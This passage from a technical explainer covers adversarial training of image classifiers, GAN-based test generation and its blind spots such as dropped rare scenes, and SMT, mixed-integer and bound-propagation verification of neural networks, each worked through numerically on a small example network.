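KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. Suppose a classifier that chooses between cat and dog gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" before the attack and 0.6 after it. The loss on the clean picture is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, which Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is about 1.24, most of it from the divergence. If the classifier instead gave "cat" a probability of 0.2 both before and after, the divergence would be zero, and only the loss on the clean picture would push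 the classifier towards the right answer. Raising β makes the classifier more stable but less accurate on clean images. The method needs one more forward pass than PGD training, which Debenedetti and colleagues found added 8% to the computation with a ten-step attack and 30% with a single step.

Neither the stability term nor the attack in virtual adversarial training uses labels, so that method can also train on unlabelled images. On those images, it can only train the network to make consistent predictions, which may be consistently wrong.

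Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the quantity that the attack maximizes in PGD training. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy is a convenient upper bound on the error, so lowering it is a sensible way to reduce errors, but an attack can raise it without causing an error.

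Their example, with numbers filled in for ten labels, compares two outputs that an attack might reach. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 0.11, one wrong label has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The network is still right, but its probabilities are almost uniform and its loss is 2.21. In the second, the correct label has 0.49 and a wrong label has 0.51, so the network is wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first output and finds no failure.

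Robey and colleagues therefore have the attack maximise the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is the margin with its sign reversed. The training step still minimises cross-entropy. The attacker's gain is no longer exactly the defender's loss, so the game is not zero-sum. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the best result. They prove that if the maximum of this objective is positive, the input that reaches it is an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists.

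The proof assumes that the search finds the largest value, which gradient steps still cannot guarantee. The example network has a single margin, and the attacks above already used it, but they still moved from 0 to −1. Robey and colleagues removed one reason why an attack may find nothing, but the local minima remain. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, do prove that PGD converges, using a related objective that is a lower bound on the error. Their guarantee covers two-layer networks, and their result for the complete training process also requires linearly separable data.

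In practice, the choice among these objectives has mattered less than one might expect. Robey and colleagues trained the same medium-sized network with several of them, stopped each run at its best point, and attacked each trained network in five ways. Under the attack that damaged it most, the network trained with PGD classified 43.64% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 43.34% for TRADES and 45.27% for the strongest version of their own method. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks and found that the objective makes a noticeable difference when training images are scarce. Once they added a million synthetic images, network size mattered more.

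### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training needs only one extra pass per batch instead of seven or ten, but it can fail in a way that the engineer won't see unless she tests with a different attack. In the table above, the network trained with FGSM classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD. Researchers call this kind of collapse catastrophic overfitting, and Zhao and colleagues list it among the main open problems of adversarial training.

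FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so it tests only the corners of the allowed set. During training, the network can learn to do well on the few inputs that FGSM produces and stay weak everywhere else. Such training could produce the example network. From x = 0 with ε = 1, FGSM can return only −1 or 1, where the margins are 0.2 and 0.7, but the network fails at 0.8.

The network scored higher on images attacked with FGSM (95.1%) than on clean ones (90.3%), although an attack should make images harder to classify. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the pattern it adds to the image can reveal that label.

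An engineer can detect catastrophic overfitting by plotting accuracy under a short PGD attack alongside accuracy under FGSM during training. When overfitting sets in, FGSM accuracy stays high or rises while PGD accuracy drops towards zero. Robey and colleagues trained a network with FGSM that scored 42.64% under ten-step PGD at its best point and 1.49% by the end of training. Its score under FGSM was about 94% at both points.

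Mądry and colleagues found that with a small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds much the same inputs as PGD. With a large ε, results against FGSM alone are very weak evidence of robustness. They mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with ε = 0.7 for pixel values between 0 and 1. But an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which a classifier can only label correctly by luck.

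### Robust overfitting

PGD training has its own, slower failure. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines.

In a typical case, Robey and colleagues trained a network against ten-step PGD and cut the learning rate after 100 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped right after the cut, peaked at 46.74%, and then fell to 39.90% by the end of the run. Accuracy on clean test images only went from 83.71% to 83.21%, so an engineer who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed the drop in robustness. The usual remedy is to attack a held-out set of images at intervals during training and keep the version of the network that does best on them.

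The cause of robust overfitting is less clear. Robey and colleagues blame the mismatch between cross-entropy and the actual error, and note that their own method barely suffers from it. When the same network was trained against a ten-step version of BETA, its robust accuracy fell only from 45.67% at its best to 45.39% at the end. This fits their explanation, but the result comes from one architecture and one image dataset. Their method also changes the attack by searching separately for each wrong label, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of loss alone made the difference. The practical gain is modest because stopping PGD training early gives nearly the same robust accuracy.

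### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017

Most groups report progress on CIFAR-10 against attacks that can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks the results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the record accuracy rose from 44%, for the network of Mądry and colleagues, to 71%, for one that Peng and others published in 2023.

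Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024 partly by using computation more efficiently. They found that the previous leading networks were too large for the number of images they were trained on. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million weights scored about one point higher than an earlier leader with 267 million. They trained the record network on 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones.

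The highest score in a July 2026 survey of the leaderboard is 75.28%, from MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training (Amini et al., 2024). According to the survey, no entry on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so someone may have achieved a higher score by 2026.

More computation will not raise robust accuracy much further. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a curve to their training runs and found that robust accuracy grows as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise a network from 60% to 61.4%. Their runs used at most a million synthetic images, which may partly explain why the curve is so flat.

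Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data as well, and fitted the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E and the two exponents are constants that they estimated from 40 training runs. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. They let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation, the formula puts robust accuracy at about 90%. That is close to the share of attacked images that people could still label correctly in the small study described earlier, so the ceiling may say as much about the benchmark as about the networks.

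Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching that human score would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their record network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the data, and it applies to one family of networks trained in one way. They conclude that progress will have to come from better training algorithms and architectures.

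### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report the new network's clean accuracy but not that of an ordinary network on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The 98 networks in the CIFAR-10 ranking described above averaged 87.49% clean accuracy, 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%.

That difference overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because many of the robust networks have designs that would not reach 99.50% with ordinary training either. When Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.59 points. But for 55 of the 96 networks in the comparison, he could not find a score for the exact design and used the score of a related design. About a quarter of the robust networks also had extra training data, which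 probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The averages include many old networks, and the gap has narrowed. The ten most robust networks average 93.65% on clean images, and MeanSparse reaches 93.6%. The gap is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, networks of similar design differ by 17.47 points on average. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the average gap is 8.52 points, even though the attack is allowed to change each pixel only half as much.

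Two captions in *VanillaBench* are almost certainly wrong, and the figures in its text and tables are the ones to use. One caption gives the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 as 27% to 64%, but the text gives 75.28% for the leading network, the same as the top score on the RobustBench leaderboard. A stronger attack cannot explain the lower figures, because Bunzel copied the robust scores from RobustBench. The other caption puts every robust network at or below 64% even on clean images, which is impossible if they average 87.49%.

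Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on clean inputs depends on how often somebody will attack the system. Compared with the ordinary network of Mądry and colleagues, their PGD-trained network loses 7.9 points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains 42.3 on attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, it makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 16% of inputs are attacked. For MeanSparse compared with the best ordinary classifier, the threshold is about 7%, assuming that attacks always fool the ordinary classifier. A camera that encounters rare scenes but no attackers is below both thresholds, and these scores don't show that adversarial training would help it with an overturned lorry.

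## Generative adversarial networks and other trained opponents

A gradient attack starts from scratch on every image. An engineer can instead train a second network to produce test inputs, which takes longer at first but then yields each new input almost instantly. The best-known network of this kind is the generator of a GAN. A plain GAN trained on road photographs is unlikely ever to produce an overturned lorry that makes a car's camera system fail, because its training objective favours typical images. To find failures, an engineer has to include the model being tested in the generator's objective or in a search over the generator's inputs.

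### What the generator minimises

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D takes an image and returns the probability that it is real. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the two on the objective

minimise over G the maximum over D of [average of ln D(x) + average of ln(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x runs over real images and z over random inputs. D raises this value by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. G lowers it by producing images that D rates as real. Training alternates between the two, with one or more gradient steps for D and then one for G.

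To see where this leads, suppose that D is always the best possible discriminator. Let p(x) be the frequency of image x in the data and g(x) its frequency among generated images. For each x, D has to pick the number d that maximises p·ln d + g·ln(1 − d). The derivative, p/d − g/(1 − d), is zero when

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)).

If a scene makes up 4 in 10,000 real images but only 1 in 10,000 generated ones, the optimal discriminator D* gives it a 0.8 probability of being real. If the two frequencies match, the probability is 0.5.

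Now put D* back into the objective. Let m = (p + g)/2 be an equal mix of real and generated images, so that D* = p/2m and 1 − D* = g/2m. The objective becomes

average over real images of ln(p/2m) + average over generated images of ln(g/2m) = −ln 4 + KL(p, m) + KL(g, m),

where KL is the same divergence as in TRADES. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, so the generator minimises −ln 4 + 2·JSD(p, g). The JSD is zero when the two distributions are identical. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), when they have no images in common.

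The generator is therefore trained only to match the frequencies in the data. Its objective doesn't depend on how any other model handles the images, so fooling a pedestrian detector doesn't improve an image's score.

The result assumes networks that can represent any function and a discriminator D that reaches its optimum before each step of the generator G. Early in training, D rejects generated images with near certainty and ln(1 − D) is almost flat, so in practice Goodfellow and colleagues trained G to maximise ln D instead. This objective has the same fixed point but gives stronger gradients.

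### The price of leaving out a rare scene

If an overturned lorry appears in 1 of every 10,000 training images, a perfect GAN will generate one equally often, or about 100 times in a million samples. Testing the camera system on those samples would reveal its failures no faster than testing it on a million new photographs.

A real GAN may never show the lorry at all, because leaving it out costs so little. Let q = 0.0001 be the scene's frequency, and suppose that the generator omits it but produces everything else in the right proportions. The missing scene adds q·ln 2 to KL(p, m). The effects of the slight surplus of ordinary scenes cancel almost exactly, so

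JSD ≈ (q/2)·ln 2 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ nats,

which is one part in 20,000 of the maximum. The discriminator also gets few chances to learn that something is missing. With 64 real images in each batch, the lorry turns up in about one batch in 157.

The JSD is higher when the generator draws the lorry badly than when it omits it. If the generator draws lorries at the right frequency but every one is recognisably fake, neither the real lorries nor the fake ones have a match in the other set of images. The JSD is then q·ln 2, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ nats, twice its value when the generator draws no lorries.

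Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a related failure, "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps many different values of z to the same image. Researchers now call this mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of similar data, such as one kind of scene. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) distinguishes it from mode drop, in which the generator ignores a mode that is hard to represent, though many papers use the terms interchangeably. Mode drop is the bigger problem for anyone looking for corner cases, and better training may not fix it. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites a proof by Arora and others that a discriminator of realistic size cannot, in general, detect dropped modes.

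### What GANs leave out in practice

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared the contents of real and generated pictures. They used a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, and measured the area each kind covered in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. For bedrooms, they combined the differences into one distance, which is zero if the statistics match. This distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Even StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

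They also took individual photographs that contained people or fences, and searched for the closest image to each that the generator's later layers could produce. If those layers cannot produce an image, neither can the whole generator. Large figures were missing from the reconstructions altogether, rather than blurred or misshapen, which fits the calculation that the generator is penalized more for drawing something badly than for omitting it.

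These reconstructions are weaker evidence than the statistics, because a search that fails to reproduce a person may have stopped at a local optimum. But when Bau and colleagues tried the method on 100 images the generator had made, it recovered them almost perfectly.

An engineer could easily overlook such gaps because the images a GAN does produce may look excellent. Some of the usual scores can miss the gaps too. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes a test in which researchers took 10,000 generated digits and replaced a growing share of the digits 1 to 9 with extra zeros. Standard precision and recall, which check whether real and generated images cover the same range, did not change until the digits 1 to 9 had disappeared completely.

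### Wasserstein and relativistic losses

The JSD has another weakness, which *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates with two parallel lines a distance θ apart. The real data lie on one line and the generator's outputs on the other. Whenever θ is not zero, the lines do not overlap and the JSD is ln 2, so its gradient is zero and cannot be used to move the outputs closer to the real data.

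They replace the JSD with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For the two lines this is θ, which shrinks steadily as they approach each other. To estimate it, they train a critic f, which can return any number but whose outputs for two images may differ by no more than the distance between the images. The Wasserstein distance is then

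the maximum over f of [average of f(x) − average of f(G(z))].

Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit on f by clipping every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they call "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient. Bau and colleagues tested this version, called WGAN-GP.

With this distance, the penalty for drawing the lorry badly can be smaller than the penalty for leaving it out. Suppose that a real lorry scene is 10 units away from ordinary road scenes and 2 units away from the generator's poor version of it. Omitting the scene adds a penalty of 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001, while drawing it badly adds 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002. Training therefore favours including the scene and improving it. But both penalties are proportional to the scene's frequency, so a small flaw in ordinary scenes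 can easily outweigh them.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that mode collapse is impossible if the critic is trained to its optimum before every generator step, because collapse happens when a generator adapts to a fixed discriminator. In practice, they trained the critic for only five steps before each generator step. WGAN-GP did worst of the three networks in the bedroom comparison, but the networks also differ in architecture, so the loss may not be the cause.

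*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) uses a more recent remedy, a relativistic loss, which pairs each generated image with a real one and depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for the two. An ordinary discriminator can separate all real images from all generated ones with a single boundary, so the generator only has to push its images just across it. The relativistic loss in effect puts a boundary near every real image.

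Huang and colleagues tested this on images of stacked digits, which form 1,000 equally common modes. When they penalized the discriminator's gradient at both real and generated images, a GAN with the classic loss produced 693 of the modes and one with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. This is a clear improvement, but each mode made up a thousandth of the data, ten times the lorry's share.

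### Adding a target model

A generator will seek out failures if its loss depends on the model under test. In AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced, the generator takes a photograph x and returns a change G(x) to add to it. With f as the target model, training minimises

loss of f(x + G(x)) on a chosen wrong label + α·(GAN loss) + β·max(0, size of G(x) − c).

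The first term of the loss is low when the target model gives the wrong label. The second uses a discriminator to keep the altered image realistic, and the third penalises changes larger than a limit c.

Suppose that real values of x in the example network with one input are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A perfect GAN hits the failing stretch no more often than random testing does. If a generator starts with the same even spread and the first term moves each output in whichever direction lowers the margin, a quarter of the outputs end up at the failure, as with PGD from random starts. The GAN term pulls the outputs back towards an even spread, and α determines how strongly. But a generator that had collapsed to a single value left of 0.5 would end at −1 and find nothing. A trained generator is a falsifier, so its training may be the reason it finds no failures.

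Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN fooled an undefended digit classifier on 98.3% of images, with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Without the discriminator, the figure fell to 91.1%. The drop is surprising because requiring realism ought to make the target harder to fool, but the discriminator may have made training more stable. Once trained, the generator altered 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimisation attack.

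Adversarially trained networks resisted much better. Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN generators against undefended networks, then tested the altered images on defended networks of the same design. The images fooled the defended networks 5.6% to 18.7% of the time on digits and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN beat both other attacks in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

AdvGAN reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public digit classifier to 88.93% when its generator was trained directly against that classifier. PGD with many restarts had already reduced the accuracy of such a network to 89.3%, so the generator was faster but barely stronger. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) describes a later variant meant to make less visible changes and produce images that also fool other models.

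AdvGAN makes only small changes to existing photographs, so it cannot invent a new scene. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, start without a photograph. They first train a GAN whose generator takes a label y as well as the random numbers z. They then keep the generator fixed and search for a z whose image the target model f misclassifies. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

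- −ln of the probability that f gives to the wrong label;
- a penalty if z moves more than a set distance from its random starting point;
- −ln of the probability that a second classifier, trained together with the GAN, gives to y.

The second term keeps the searches from all ending at the same image, and the third is meant to ensure that the image still shows a y. The specification requires f to label as y any image that people would recognise as a y, and the generator supplies candidates from that set.

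### Checking the labels of generated images

The altered images from AdvGAN can keep their original labels as long as the changes are small. An entirely new image has only the label that the engineer asked the generator for, and the generator may have produced something else. Song and colleagues' second classifier cannot guarantee that the label is correct, because it may recognise a digit in an image that doesn't look realistic to people, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out.

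Song and colleagues therefore paid people to label the images. Five workers labelled each image or marked it as not legitimate, and the majority answer was used. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority agreed with the known label 99.6% of the time. The researchers then generated 10,000 digits to try to fool each of two networks with certified defences. For many images, a verifier had proved that small changes could not alter these networks' answers.

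The workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one network and 88.8% for the other. Song and colleagues call these figures success rates. Because the search kept only images that the network misclassified, the rates measure how often the generator drew the intended digit, not how often the network fails on plausible digits. The rates were much lower for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%, so the workers did not recognise about half of those "counterexamples" as 1s.

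The remaining images are real failures of networks with robustness proofs. For the second network, the verifier had certified 94.2% of test images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The failures are compatible with the proofs because the proofs cover only small changes to existing images, and the generated digits differ from those images by more than that.

The search also succeeded against the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, where 85.2% of the images showed the intended digit. Song and colleagues then gave those images to other networks. A network of the same design, trained without adversarial training, classified 95.1% of them correctly. Most of the images therefore exposed weaknesses of the attacked network and were not hard in general. This makes them useful for repairing that network but a poor guide to which inputs will be difficult in use.

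In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested three public driving models without hand-labelling. They trained a GAN-based translator on sunny road footage and on videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to change the weather in the sunny footage. Since the road is the same, a driving model should choose nearly the same steering angle for both versions of a frame, so they counted the frames on which the two angles differed by more than a set amount.

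| Driving model | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

The rule flags many frames, but some may be false alarms. In rain, every inconsistent angle from Autumn was off by more than 40°, which looks more like a breakdown than a misjudged bend. Autumn steers partly by the apparent movement between frames. If the translator renders the rain differently in each frame, this could add movement that real rain would not. The translator might also leave out a car or a person, as the GANs that Bau and colleagues studied did. As with rendered scenes, a model that makes the same mistake in both versions passes.

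In DeepRoad, Zhang and colleagues used the driving models only to test the finished images. The generator was not trained to find weather that causes driving errors, so the method is closer to random testing with more realistic images than to an adversarial attack.

### Opponents that guess the source or disturb the learner

Domain-adversarial training uses a discriminator for a different purpose. Suppose that an engineer has labelled photographs taken by day and unlabelled ones taken at night. One network turns each photograph into a list of features, a second predicts the label from the features, and a third predicts whether the photograph came from the day or the night collection. The third network minimises its own source loss, while the other two minimise

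label loss − λ·(source loss).

The feature network thus learns features that help predict the label but not the source. The source predictor is a GAN discriminator applied to features. If it is optimal and receives both sources equally often, its loss is ln 2 minus the JSD between the day and night features. The feature network therefore minimises the label loss plus λ times that divergence. If it succeeds, a label predictor trained on day features may work at night.

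This can make the detector worse when the content of the two collections differs. Suppose that pedestrians appear in 10% of the day photographs and 50% of the night ones. Someone who knew only whether a photograph showed a pedestrian could guess its source correctly 70% of the time. Features that contain no information about the source therefore cannot be enough to detect every pedestrian, and a large λ makes the detector worse. The method also doesn't look for failing inputs, but it is a possible repair once an engineer knows that night scenes cause failures.

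In reinforcement learning, the opponent can be a second agent that acts during the same run. The learner controls the car, say, and the opponent controls the wind, the grip of the road or another driver. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, they pursue opposite goals:

maximise over the learner's policy the minimum over the opponent's policy of the average total reward.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Training usually alternates, with one agent's policy fixed while the other improves. Here is a small example with invented rewards, in which the learner decides when to brake and the opponent decides whether the road is icy:

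| Learner's choice | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Brake late | 10 | −100 |
| Brake early | 8 | 5 |

If one road in 1,000 is icy, braking late scores 9.89 points on average and braking early scores about 8.00, so ordinary training teaches the car to brake late. Braking early scores higher on average only when more than about 1.9% of roads are icy. Against an opponent that can always choose ice, braking late scores −100 and braking early scores 5, so the car learns to brake early, however rare ice really is. It then scores 2 points less on every dry road than it would by braking late.

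The opponent needs limits, because one that can put a wall in front of the car at the last moment wins every time, and the learner learns nothing. It also needs a suitable reward. An opponent rewarded only for lowering the learner's total reward may learn to delay the car rather than cause a crash. An engineer looking for violations of the braking rule could reward the opponent for lowering the drive's robustness value, and any negative value reached within the opponent's limits would be a counterexample.

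An opponent that finds nothing may have learned badly, and alternating training can cycle instead of converging, as Balcan and colleagues proved for a simpler game. Even a learner that withstands its opponent may have other faults. In a review of adversarial training in robotics, Zhao and colleagues cite a warning from Lechner and others that the resulting controllers may become unstable while moving between states, or make consistent errors under certain conditions.

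### GANs beside diffusion models

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, have replaced GANs for most image generation. Huang and colleagues attribute part of GANs' decline to their reputation for unstable training and to network designs that had changed little since 2015. Diffusion models also supply the extra training images in several of the adversarial training methods that Zhao and colleagues review.

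Their own GAN, R3GAN, combines the relativistic loss with a modern design. They report that it compares favourably with diffusion models on several standard image collections. On a collection of faces, it scored 2.75 against 3.78 for the older StyleGAN2 on the usual measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. These results, from January 2025, show that GANs can still compete on research benchmarks, but not that a GAN could match the large diffusion models of 2026 on arbitrary scenes. A GAN can also have a good average distance and still leave out a lorry.

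GANs still have one practical advantage over diffusion models for finding failures, because they produce an image in a single pass. A search like Song and colleagues' needs a gradient through the generator at every step, which takes far less computation for one pass than for many denoising steps. According to Zhao and colleagues, Poursaeed and others use StyleGAN in this way to create adversarial variations of training images.

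A single pass also makes a generator easier to verify. The benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2025, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, include one named "cgan", the usual abbreviation for a conditional GAN, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record. A conditional generator takes a label or some other condition as well as random numbers. If an engineer connects its output to a classifier f, the two form one network, and she can state the specification

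for every z in a given box, f(G(z, y)) = y.

A proof would cover every image that the generator can make from that box, whereas Song and colleagues could only sample such images. But it would not cover scenes that the generator leaves out, and it would certify a wrong answer wherever the generator makes an image that is not of class y.

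## Finding counterexamples with a solver

Gradient attacks, generators and trained opponents are all falsifiers, so none of them can show that a network has no counterexamples. A solver can, because it treats the network as a set of equations and inequalities and works out whether any allowed input could break the specification, instead of running the network on one input at a time.

### Writing the network as constraints

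The solver looks for a counterexample, so the engineer gives it the negation of the specification. The one-input example network should have a margin above 0 for every x from −1 to 1. The negation is that some x in that range has a margin of 0 or less. With a name for every intermediate value, the question is whether any numbers satisfy all of these lines:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- s₁ = x + 1, s₂ = x − 0.5, s₃ = x − 0.8
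- z₁ = ReLU(s₁), z₂ = ReLU(s₂), z₃ = ReLU(s₃)
- y = 0.2 + 0.4z₁ − 3.4z₂ + 7z₃
- y ≤ 0

If such numbers exist, x is a counterexample, and papers usually report the result as SAT, for "satisfiable". If they don't, the specification holds, and the result is reported as UNSAT. For a classifier, the last line becomes a list of inequalities joined by "or", one for each wrong label whose score might exceed the correct label's.

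Everything here is linear except the ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on, with s ≥ 0 and z = s, or off, with s ≤ 0 and z = 0. Once each one is fixed as on or off, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming can solve large sets of those quickly. But n ReLUs allow 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for the example and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs. SMT solving, mixed-integer programming and bound propagation differ mainly in how they avoid trying every combination.

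### SMT solving

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver makes the choices one at a time and checks after each whether the linear constraints still have a solution. On the example network, it might proceed as follows.

1. Since x is at least −1, s₁ cannot be negative, so the first ReLU is always on. Four combinations remain.
2. The solver tries the second ReLU off and the third on. This requires x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.8, which is impossible. The solver records that these two choices cannot go together.
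3. It tries both off. Then y = 0.2 + 0.4(x + 1), which is at least 0.2 and contradicts y ≤ 0.
4. It tries the second on and the third off. Then y = 2.3 − 3x for x between 0.5 and 0.8, and y ≤ 0 whenever x is at least 0.767. The solver returns one such value, perhaps x = 0.78, where the margin is −0.04.

The solver stops at the first solution, which need not be the worst one. Recording the conflict in step 2 saved no work in this example, but in a large network one recorded conflict can rule out a vast number of combinations. This technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, comes from solvers for pure logic. The verifier NeuralSAT uses it, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

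### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The engineer gives each ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If l and u are lower and upper limits on the ReLU's input s, with l negative and u positive, four inequalities replace the equation z = ReLU(s):

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l·(1 − a).

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force z to be 0, and the second requires s ≤ 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal s, and the first requires s ≥ 0. The program minimises y, so it searches for the worst margin rather than just any violation.

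The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. On the example network, the limits for the second ReLU are l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, and this relaxed problem has a minimum of −0.61 at x = 0.8. The true margin can't be lower than that, but it may be higher. The relaxed solution has a = 0.9 for the second ReLU, but a must be 0 or 1, so the solver tries each value in turn. The minimum is 0.2 with a = 0 and −0.1 with a = 1, so the true minimum is −0.1, at x = 0.8.

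The limits l and u strongly affect how much work remains for the solver. Limits of −100 and 100 would also be correct for the second ReLU, but the first relaxed minimum would then be about −170. Partly for this reason, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, computes tight limits before it passes a small network to a mixed-integer solver.

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that SMT and mixed-integer methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors, which perform thousands of simple calculations at once. They also note that mixed-integer programs suit only certain structures, such as fairly shallow ReLU networks. Some of them developed α,β-CROWN, a rival to these methods, but the competition results below support their argument on speed.

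### Interval and linear bounds

Bound propagation works out limits on the output for a whole set of inputs without solving any program. The simplest version passes an interval through each operation. For x between −1 and 1, the example's three ReLUs return values in these ranges:

- ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2.
- ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
- ReLU(x − 0.8) lies between 0 and 0.2.

The margin is therefore at least 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 − 3.4 × 0.5 + 7 × 0 = −1.5. The same calculation with the opposite ends gives an upper limit of 2.4. Because these limits lie on either side of zero, they don't show whether the margin can be negative. The lower limit is loose because it combines the first ReLU's value at x = −1 with the second's value at x = 1, and x can't be both at once.

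Linear bounds avoid part of this error by keeping x as a variable. They put straight lines above and below each ReLU whose state is still undecided. If the input s of a ReLU runs from l to u, the line above it joins its two end points:

ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The line below can be α·s for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the first ReLU is always on and equals x + 1 exactly. The second lowers the margin, so the bound needs the line above it, which is 0.25(x + 1). The third raises the margin, so the bound needs a line below it. With α = 0, the result is

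f(x) ≥ 0.2 + 0.4(x + 1) − 3.4 × 0.25(x + 1) = 0.2 − 0.45(x + 1).

This has a minimum of −0.7 at x = 1. A slope of about 0.064 raises the bound to −0.61, the same value the relaxed mixed-integer program gives. α,β-CROWN uses gradients to find good slopes, which are the α in its name.

In a network with many inputs, the result has the form f(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b. We can find the minimum of this linear bound over a box without a search, as with the linear classifier at the start. Li and colleagues extend linear bounds to any function built from simple steps, including sines and other curves, by drawing lines above and below each step.

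### Branch and bound on the example

When a bound settles nothing, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately. It drops any part with a positive lower bound and splits the others again. In the example network, the ReLUs switch at 0.5 and 0.8, and splitting there leaves three pieces:

| Range of x | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.5 | −0.61 | −0.1 |
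| −1 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | −0.78 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The first piece is safe, because its margin is never below 0.2. That one bound covers infinitely many inputs, three quarters of the allowed range. On each of the other two pieces the network is a straight line, so the linear bound is exact, and the lowest point is at x = 0.8. Running the network there gives

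0.2 + 0.4 × 1.8 − 3.4 × 0.3 + 7 × 0 = −0.1,

which confirms the counterexample. PGD from x = 0 had missed it altogether.

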